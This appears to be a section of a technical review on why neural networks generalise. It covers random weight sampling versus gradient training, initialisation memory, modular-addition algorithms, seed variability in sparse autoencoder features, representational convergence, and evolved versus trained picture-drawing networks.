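Guessing weights at random until they fit the training data is infeasible with ten classes and hundreds of examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It limits every weight to +1 or −1 so that the number of settings is finite, though even its smallest network has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ of them.

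Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Let g(A, Q) be the current estimate of the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The walk accepts a move to a setting with accuracies A′ and Q′ with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)),

and after every step it raises the estimate for the combination where it now stands. Common combinations soon get high estimates, which pushes the walk towards rare ones. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the algorithm makes the increases smaller and continues, until the estimates settle. The longest run took 645 hours.

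The table gives the smallest network's test accuracies on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image, and "gradient" is the test accuracy from full-batch training adapted to binary weights.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient |
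|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. They compared twelve combinations of three architectures, two datasets, and training with or without minibatches. The advantage shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 images, but grew in four of them between 300 and 600. At 600 images, it still ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

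The gap may narrow partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. In the table, with 30 images, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors on digits as trained ones, and with 600 they make 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Whether the advantage shrinks therefore depends partly on how it is measured.

The size of the training set may explain some of the conflicting results. Pakman and colleagues point to another 2026 study, by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets and a sampling method from molecular dynamics. In many of its models, the most common low-loss networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained ones, or better. Neither study settles what happens in large language models, and networks with binary weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

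### Width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where the network has to recover a matrix from partial measurements. They proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as the width grows and better as the depth grows. They describe the width result as the first proof of a case where Guess and Check is inferior to gradient descent.

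A 2 × 2 matrix with three visible entries, all equal to 1, shows why width and depth can have different effects. If the matrix has rank 1, the hidden entry must also be 1. In a product of two random factors with a very wide layer between them, each entry is a sum of many random terms and the four entries are almost independent, so matching the visible three gives almost no information about the fourth. In a product of many random 2 × 2 matrices with Gaussian entries, each additional matrix typically doubles the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller, which reaches about 1,000 after ten matrices. Deep random products are therefore nearly rank 1, so settings that match the visible entries tend to get the hidden one right.

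Experiments on image networks do not show the same pattern.

| Work | Setting | Random fitting networks when wider | When deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | matrix factorisation | worse | better |
| Peleg and Hein | two classes, up to 32 images | about the same | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | ten classes, binary weights, up to 600 images | better in five of six comparisons | better in three, worse in three |

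Peleg and Hein found that increasing width improved generalisation in networks trained with SGD but not in random networks, so they attribute this benefit to the optimiser. Increasing depth worsened generalisation in random networks and either worsened it or made no difference in networks trained with SGD. They attribute this to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often generalise well when trained on enough data.

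### Why random networks generalise at all

A short calculation shows when Guess and Check must succeed. Suppose a random draw computes exactly the right function with probability p. A network with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). At least a fraction p of all draws fit the data, so the chance that the first fitting network has an error rate above ε is at most e^(−εn)/p. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is therefore at most

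[ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.74%. Finding such a network by guessing could take about 10³⁰ attempts, but the limit doesn't depend on how long the search takes.

The probability p can be much larger than you would expect from the number of weights. Suppose a network with 5 units per layer computes the right function. A network with 1,000 units per layer can contain a copy of it, as long as the 5 copied units in each layer take no input from the other 995. In each layer, this fixes the 5,000 weights entering those 5 units and leaves the other 995,000 free.

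With continuous weights, exact copies of a small network inside a larger one have zero volume, so a proof must allow for small changes in every weight. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) do this for deep ReLU networks with bounded weights. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n training examples has an error rate of at most order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 150,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. They also prove a weaker guarantee for data with some wrong labels, which the random network must fit too. Both results are upper limits on the error of a random fitting network, so SGD may still do better.

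More generally, random networks favour simple functions. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied networks with yes-or-no inputs and found that the probability of drawing a function f is roughly limited by

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)),

where K(f) measures the complexity of f in bits. With small starting weights, a is 1, so raising the complexity from 10 bits to 30 lowers the limit by a factor of a million. Larger starting weights make a smaller. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so when a is below 1, the many complex functions together can outweigh the simple ones, and generalisation suffers. (This effect of scale occurs in networks with saturating units, unlike the bias-free ReLU networks above.)

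Pakman and colleagues therefore argue that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias and is not a separate explanation. Simple functions take up a large volume, so if the true rule is simple, most networks that fit the training data generalise. They add that how well a network generalises depends on the new data as well as on its weights and training data. In the experiment with digits and an added pixel, for instance, a network that relies on the pixel generalises perfectly if new images keep it and badly if they don't. Their objection seems right, although Guess and Check still measures how much an architecture's bias contributes on a particular task.

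### Initialisation memory

If training preserved the preferences of random networks, the starting weights would visibly affect the result. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the scale of the starting weights. Its measure, initialisation memory, is the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across starting scales.

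They trained ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10, using 25 starting scales from 0.1 to 2.5 and ten random seeds for each. With SGD, an initial step size of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy was above 99.5% throughout. The table shows how the spread changed with the training recipe. The SGD variants with other step sizes or penalties used five scales.

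| Training recipe, batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001, 300 passes | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| AdamW, step size 0.001 | 4.7 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, step size 0.001 | 4.0 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, squared-norm penalty of strength 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Standard SGD recipe: step size 0.1, momentum, weight decay, augmentation | 0.0 |

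The standard recipe also gave the best test accuracy in the study, 94.2%. The large spread is therefore specific to SGD with small steps and no regularisation.

Das and colleagues use the two-weight network, in which gradient flow conserves w₁² − w₂², to explain the differences. Weight decay shrinks w₁² − w₂² by an amount that depends on λ times the sum of the step sizes. In the ResNet experiments with a step size η of 0.01, the spread was 17.4 points when this product was 0.94 and less than 1 point when it was 4.7. The effect of minibatch noise grows with the sum of η² divided by the batch size. This sum was only about 0.012 after 5,000 passes with small steps, which explains why longer training didn't help.

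Adam breaks the conservation law much faster than gradient descent does. From (0.5, 1) with η = 0.1, one step of Adam changes w₁² − w₂² from −0.75 to −0.85, while a gradient step hardly changes it. Adam's step moves the difference farther from zero, so breaking the law does not by itself guarantee that training removes the influence of the starting weights. Das and colleagues therefore use these calculations to organise the evidence and do not offer a theorem for ResNets.

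The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the total inputs to each unit to a standard mean and variance over the batch. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant then leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the starting scale should have little effect on which functions random networks compute, and the volume of good solutions cannot easily explain the 26.5-point spread. The starting scale does affect training, because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, and each step changes large weights relatively little. The experiment is therefore a strong test of whether the path taken in training matters, though it only weakly tests whether random networks' bias towards simple functions survives training.

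Gradient descent accounts for only part of the standard recipe's success. The recipe also includes weight decay, which changes the objective, and augmentation, which changes the data. Only the step size, batches and momentum change the path gradient descent takes for a given objective and dataset.

### Shampoo and forgetting earlier tasks

The optimiser can also affect properties that ordinary test accuracy does not measure. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, examined how much networks forget when they learn several tasks in sequence. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how the slopes of different weights vary together. For a gradient matrix G, its basic update is

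W ← W − ηL^(−1/4)GR^(−1/4),

where L and R are running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG. On the first step this reduces to UVᵀ, the same update as Muon's.

In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned three versions of the handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. All three optimisers started from the same weights, with settings tuned separately for each, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy on the three tasks at the end, because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their hidden activity also had a lower effective rank.

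In a second experiment, a network trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and a smaller step size didn't help. A network trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its hidden activity differed more between classes.

Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo avoids unnecessary movements that would spread the representation over more dimensions. The low rank is surprising because Shampoo is closely related to Muon, which produced higher-rank weights than SGD in the routing experiment. The tasks and training recipes differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about rank. Pascanu and colleagues use their small experiments to illustrate a position.

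A change of architecture can have the same effect as a change of optimiser, which complicates the whole dispute over which of them produces the result. Suppose, for example, that each weight θ is replaced with φ|φ| and φ is trained by gradient flow. The weight θ then moves as if its slope had been multiplied by 4|θ|, which favours sparse solutions, as the difference of squares did in least squares. Applying that factor in the optimiser, without replacing the weights, gives the same path, so attributing the preference for sparsity to the architecture or to the optimiser is only a choice of description.

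### Training without gradients

Chiang and colleagues also tried Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time, and a greedy random search near the best weights found so far. These methods allowed larger training sets than Guess and Check did, and test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. The researchers acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, since a local search may itself be biased toward certain solutions.

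Evolutionary methods have trained networks with millions of weights on some game-playing and control tasks, and visitors to the website Picbreeder bred image-generating networks by choosing pictures they liked. But some evolutionary methods approximate gradient descent. Evolution strategies try many small random changes to the weights and shift the weights towards the changes that score well. On average, this follows the gradient of the score, smoothed over nearby weights.

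A random direction among N weights captures on average only 1/N of the gradient's squared length. *How to Guess a Gradient* (Singhal, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods based on slopes along random directions have struggled to scale beyond small networks. The paper improves the guesses by using the gradient's structure. The gradient for layer k's weights is δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ. The forward pass supplies the activities h, so only the δ's are unknown, and there are far fewer of them than weights.

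Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, used evolution for only part of the process. For each training image, they evolved patterns of hidden activity that led an untrained network to the right label, then trained a deeper network by gradient descent to reproduce those patterns. Without data augmentation, the deeper network's test accuracy was 88.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.1% for SGD alone, and 61.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.3%. With augmentation, SGD's lead grew to 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on CIFAR-100.

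The hidden activity of the SGD networks was very different from the evolved patterns, with a cosine distance close to 1, the value for unrelated vectors. But this measure compares activity unit by unit, so renumbering the hidden units could also produce a large distance. A second measure, which does not depend on the numbering, also showed differences in how the two kinds of network separated the classes during training. Gradient descent can therefore produce a different representation from the one that ordinary training on the labels produces, even when test accuracy is nearly the same.

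## Whether separate training runs reach the same internal solution

When people train the same network twice, they usually change only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the batches. The two networks tend to reach about the same accuracy, but they may work differently inside. Researchers who study the inner workings of one network need to know how far their findings apply to networks trained with other seeds.

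Two networks can have matching weights, have similar hidden activity, or run the same algorithm, meaning they go through the same steps to get from input to output. To compare weights, researchers first pair each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall.

### Modular addition and grokking

Much of the evidence comes from modular addition, where a network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network gets each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes between 3 and 5.

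In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking on tasks of this kind. In grokking, a network fits the training examples long before it generalises. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages. The network first memorises the training examples, with units that already contain rough versions of useful wave patterns. In the two generalisation stages that follow, weight decay removes the leftover noise and refines the patterns. As in the two-weight network, weight decay keeps moving the weights after the training error has almost vanished. Other researchers describe grokking as a move from the lazy regime to feature learning.

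After training, each hidden unit's incoming weights follow a cosine wave across the numbers 0 to p − 1. He and colleagues prove, for gradient flow on units that square their total input, that the frequency that comes to dominate each unit is the one with the largest starting strength and the best initial match between the unit's incoming and outgoing waves. A different random seed therefore gives the same unit a different frequency. However, in a network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU units, the units together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

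Their proof begins by writing the weights as a sum of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this approach assumes that waves are the right description and doesn't explain why gradient descent finds them from the data.

### The Clock algorithm

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer could add with such waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method the Clock. It places each number a on a circle,

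E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, the number 10 sits at 300°, or (0.5, −0.866), and 3 sits at 90°, or (0, 1). The network then adds the angles using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

For 10 and 3, these give (0.866, 0.5), the point at 30°, which represents 1. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by cos w(a + b − c). The correct answer, 1, has a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each have a score of 0.866.

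With p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could change the answer. Networks therefore use several frequencies at once. If a network adds up the scores for k = 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer gets 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets about 1.94.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock has to multiply the two inputs. A transformer's attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by weights that depend on other positions. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with constant attention, which cannot do this multiplication, and found that they learned a different method.

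The Pizza algorithm uses the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two vectors:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. The midpoint for 0 and 1 is (0.933, 0.25), also at 15°, and the one for 6 and 7 is (−0.933, −0.25), on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only needs to find the line nearest the midpoint, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

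To do so, it must double the angle and treat opposite points alike. Absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. For the midpoint (x, y), one version computes

α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2,

then scores each candidate by α cos wc + β sin wc. For 10 and 3, α is 0.183 and β is 0.095. The answer 1 scores 0.206, ahead of 0 with 0.183 and 2 with 0.174.

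Trained networks spread this step over many units. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that each unit's outgoing wave is shifted twice as far as its incoming wave. When the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over units approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. The exact value of that integral is proportional to cos w(a + b − c). The same doubling appears in networks without attention (He et al.).

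The Pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

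### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza algorithm, the correct answer's score contains the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it depends on the distance between the inputs, unlike in the Clock. They also compared the slopes of a score with respect to the two input vectors. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the vectors, so the slopes are equal. In the Clock they generally differ, because the slope for one factor of a product depends on the other factor. The average cosine similarity between the slopes was 0.99 in a network with constant attention and 0.33 in one with ordinary attention.

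Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. With mostly constant attention, the one-layer networks used the Pizza algorithm. Once the share of ordinary attention passed a fairly sharp threshold, they used the Clock. The threshold was higher in wider networks, and Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width improves the ReLU layer more than it improves attention. Architecture therefore influenced which algorithm the networks learned, although all of them answered every validation question correctly.

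The two algorithms do not cover every case. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers, passed a strict test for number vectors arranged in a circle. In some of the others, the vectors lay along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a calculation modulo 12 into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. For example, 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 1, so the answer modulo 12 is 1.

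With p = 12, a cosine wave of frequency 4 has the same value at 1, 4, 7 and 10, so a unit using it responds to the remainder modulo 3. Because 59 is prime, p = 59 has no such exact groups, but a wave of frequency 17 still has similar values at numbers that are 7 apart, since 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. A unit with this frequency is on for a group such as 45, 52, 0, 7, 14 and further numbers at the same spacing, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency favours one group of candidate answers, and several frequencies together leave only one answer.

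They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, when p = 59, five random frequencies have at least a 0.9 probability of putting the correct answer's score more than 0.5 above every other score. When p is a thousand times larger, eleven are enough for the same guarantee. In trained transformers and perceptrons with a learned vector for each number, the number of frequencies used grew about logarithmically. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no learned vectors used about p/2 frequencies, and the researchers do not know why.

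In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much the same group, go further and argue that the Clock as originally described does not occur in practice. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. For units sharing a frequency, the total inputs in the first hidden layer formed a flat disc in both the Clock network and the Pizza network, with two directions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Adding the two vectors produces a disc. This is good evidence that the two networks are more alike than their names suggest. But their scores and slopes behaved differently in the earlier tests, so the shared disc cannot fully describe them.

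Whether two networks count as the same depends on the level of description. Suppose one run uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44 and another uses 5, 12 and 26, all with perfect circles of equal size. Reordering units cannot make their weights match. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure that compares the dot products between all pairs of inputs, gives their number vectors a similarity of exactly 0, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. Yet both networks may add by the same steps. Conversely, an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza with the same frequencies have identical number vectors, so their CKA similarity is 1, but they combine those vectors differently.

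If the solutions are described abstractly enough, the question becomes trivial, since every accurate network computes a + b modulo p. The abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues is more specific, because it predicts how many frequencies a network needs and when its units switch on. A network that had memorised a table of answers would not fit those predictions.

### Seeds that disagree about a rule

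The networks trained on modular addition at least agree on the answers. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) found that runs with different random seeds can agree throughout training and then disagree when a document changes slightly. They trained transformers with 26 million weights on an invented language in which a document might state several times that a box is red and later state once that it is blue. Asked for the colour, the network should give the latest value. In every training document the latest value was also the rarest, so a network could get the same loss by giving either the latest value or the rarest one.

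To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang changed every "red" after the first to "blue". Blue is still the latest value, but red is now the rarest. If the edit makes the network favour red more than before, the network is responding to rarity. They measured how often this happened over 400 documents, for 25 versions of the language with three seeds each.

All 75 networks had an accuracy of at least 99.9% on ordinary documents, but in 13 of the 25 versions, the share of documents showing the rarity response differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme case, the shares for the three seeds were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. The standard error from the choice of documents was at most 0.025, so testing one of these networks on more documents would have made its result look more certain without revealing that other seeds gave different results.

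Other aspects of training were repeatable across seeds. Before learning to look up the right item, many networks copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. The more often the old value was repeated, the sooner networks learned to do the lookup properly. The average time this took ranged across seeds from 4,220 to 6,100 updates with three repetitions, and from 740 to 1,180 with eight. More repetition also generally made the rarity response more common, averaged over seeds.

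Some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early. Doubling the training schedule, with the same seed and data, changed the share by up to 0.55. Liao and Liang cannot say how much of the variation would disappear with longer training.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise, and that this is a choice about what needs explaining. In the invented language, the average over the three networks describes the effect of repetition well but might not describe any of them individually.

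### Comparing features with sparse autoencoders

Large models have too many units to compare by hand, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the hidden activity of a finished model. It rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of thousands. Many features seem to have a clear meaning, such as "adverbs of frequency".

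Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each pair on the same fixed language model, and changed only the SAE's random seed. On Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% of the features had a close match in the other SAE. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, 30% had a close match.

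Each comparison behind these percentages involved only one language model, so the variation came from the SAEs. The percentages are therefore not evidence that networks learn different features, although they are often quoted that way. This variation also limits what SAEs can show about separately trained models. If two SAEs trained on the same model share 42% of their features, finding 40% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models would be no evidence that the models differ.

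The overlap also depends on how researchers train and compare the SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) required a cosine similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.7 and found an overlap of about 20%. That overlap had risen with longer training.

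Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the features that rarely reappeared did little harm to the reconstruction of the activity or to the model's predictions. These features differed between SAEs but covered much the same region of the activity space, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. This explains part of the instability, because the region can be a stable property of the model even when the individual features are not.

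Other evidence suggests that some features are more stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that small SAEs find the most common features in the data and larger ones add rarer ones. On two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These comparisons again use SAEs on a fixed model, so they support stable features within a model but don't show whether a retrained model would have them.

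### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the boldest claim for convergence. According to the hypothesis, networks' representations approach a shared statistical model of the world as the networks become larger and more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the idea by describing images and text as projections of one underlying reality.

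Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score was the average fraction of the ten pictures whose captions were also among the ten captions, which would be about 1% by chance. More capable language models had higher scores. In 2025, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* also reported agreement between vision and language models, and found that it reflected fine distinctions that people make.

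*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. With many units and few examples, even unrelated patterns of activity overlap by chance, which raises measures such as CKA. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

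They corrected for both by shuffling which picture went with which caption and recalculating the final score many times. The corrected score is

(observed − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if that is negative, where τ is a score that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time. An observed similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

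*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes related results in which the trend with model size weakens when distances have to match more closely.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even the agreement about neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection, which shows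 agreement about broad categories. The ten neighbours in the original test were also about 1% of the collection, so what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement was fairly coarse.

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement with vision models levelled off as the language models got better at reasoning tests, although it partly kept rising as they got better at ordinary language prediction. Longer captions increased this agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, after which it stalled.

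The evidence for convergence is much stronger for models trained on the same kind of data. On the enlarged collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had neighbour scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from different families also ranked the distances between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These models differed in far more than their seeds, but much of their training data probably overlapped, so the result does not show that different data would lead to the same geometry.

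## Networks with the same output and different internal representations

Separately trained language and vision models usually differ in their outputs as well as their hidden activity, so it is hard to tell whether the internal differences matter. Comparing two networks that compute the same function is a cleaner test. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Website visitors bred one over many generations, and gradient descent trained the other to copy its output. Only the bred network was orderly inside. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models contain the same kind of disorder as the trained network.

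### Networks that draw pictures

Each of these networks is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which draws a single image. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates x and y, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Its hidden units use several functions, including sines, sigmoids and bell curves. A unit that applies a bell curve to x has the same activity at x and −x, which makes left–right symmetry easy to produce.

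A hidden unit also has one value per pixel, so researchers can draw its activity as a picture. On a grid of 256 × 256 pixels, that picture shows how the unit responds to all 65,536 inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for researchers to do the same with its units.

The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008. Visitors saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced the next 15 by randomly changing and combining the parents' networks. Visitors could publish an image, and others could continue breeding from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset with the ancestry of 9,758 published images.

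Visitors to the site had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting. The site's algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), started with tiny networks and occasionally added a unit or a connection. In the skull's ancestry, left–right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before the image looked like a skull.

### The skull and its copy

The evolved network had irregular wiring, with some connections that skipped layers. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation by adding units that pass values unchanged through the skipped layers. They then trained a network with the same layered architecture from random weights, using 100,000 updates to match the colour of every pixel. They call the method SGD, but each update used the whole image, so there was no minibatch noise. The trained network's image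 looks identical to the evolved network's.

The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in early layers and persist through later ones. Separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network's units share only 24 distinct activity patterns. In the trained copy, Kumar and colleagues found no symmetric encoding of the skull in any of the 12 layers before the output. Many units show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

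They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained copy, the changes distorted the image and almost always broke its symmetry. Results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem, while in the trained apple network a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem. Trained networks that used only ReLU units were disordered too.

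Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept, such as the shape of the skull's two matching halves, with several disconnected and redundant mechanisms. "Entangled" means mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism and independent concepts stay separate.

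Two tiny networks that both compute |x| show the difference. Network A has one hidden unit with activity |x|, and network B has two ReLU units, one on for positive x and the other for negative x:

A: f(x) = |x|, B: f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

All the output weights are 1. Raising A's output weight to 1.5 gives 1.5|x|, which is still symmetric. Raising one of B's output weights to 1.5 changes only one side.

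Braun and colleagues had already proved that linear networks can produce the same outputs with different hidden activity. In the skull example, ordinary training reached a disordered solution although an orderly one existed in the same architecture. Extending this result to language models requires assuming that the disorder is real and not an accident of how researchers view the units, that gradient descent causes it, that training on a single picture is representative of training on a huge dataset, and that internal order matters even when outputs agree.

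### Viewing the units in another basis

Examining hidden units one at a time can miss structure in their combinations. In network B, neither unit is symmetric, but their sum is exactly |x|, so rotating the hidden layer would reveal a symmetric feature.

Kumar and colleagues checked for this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activity varies most. The copy looked slightly more organised along these directions, but still far less organised than the evolved network. They also changed whole columns of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on any particular basis. The evolved network's skull kept its symmetry and changed in meaningful ways, while the copy's skull became distorted.

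These checks make it unlikely that the difference comes only from the choice of units, but they do not show that the copy lacks symmetric features. Network B would also fail the random-direction test, because its output stays symmetric only if both output weights change equally. Its hidden layer contains the symmetric feature |x| and an asymmetric feature, x, which the output doesn't use. The test therefore shows that the copy's layers contain a lot of asymmetric activity that can affect the output, whichever basis one uses.

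Researchers made most of these judgements by eye, and later researchers have tried to replace them with measurements. Kevin Xu's 2026 undergraduate thesis applied image-analysis measures to pictures of hidden activity, including total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their score is the fraction of weights for which the answer was yes.

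### What causes the disorder

The two skull networks differ in more than the use of gradient descent. The evolved network had no fixed target, grew from a small network and passed through many rounds of human selection. Any of these differences could have made its internal representations orderly.

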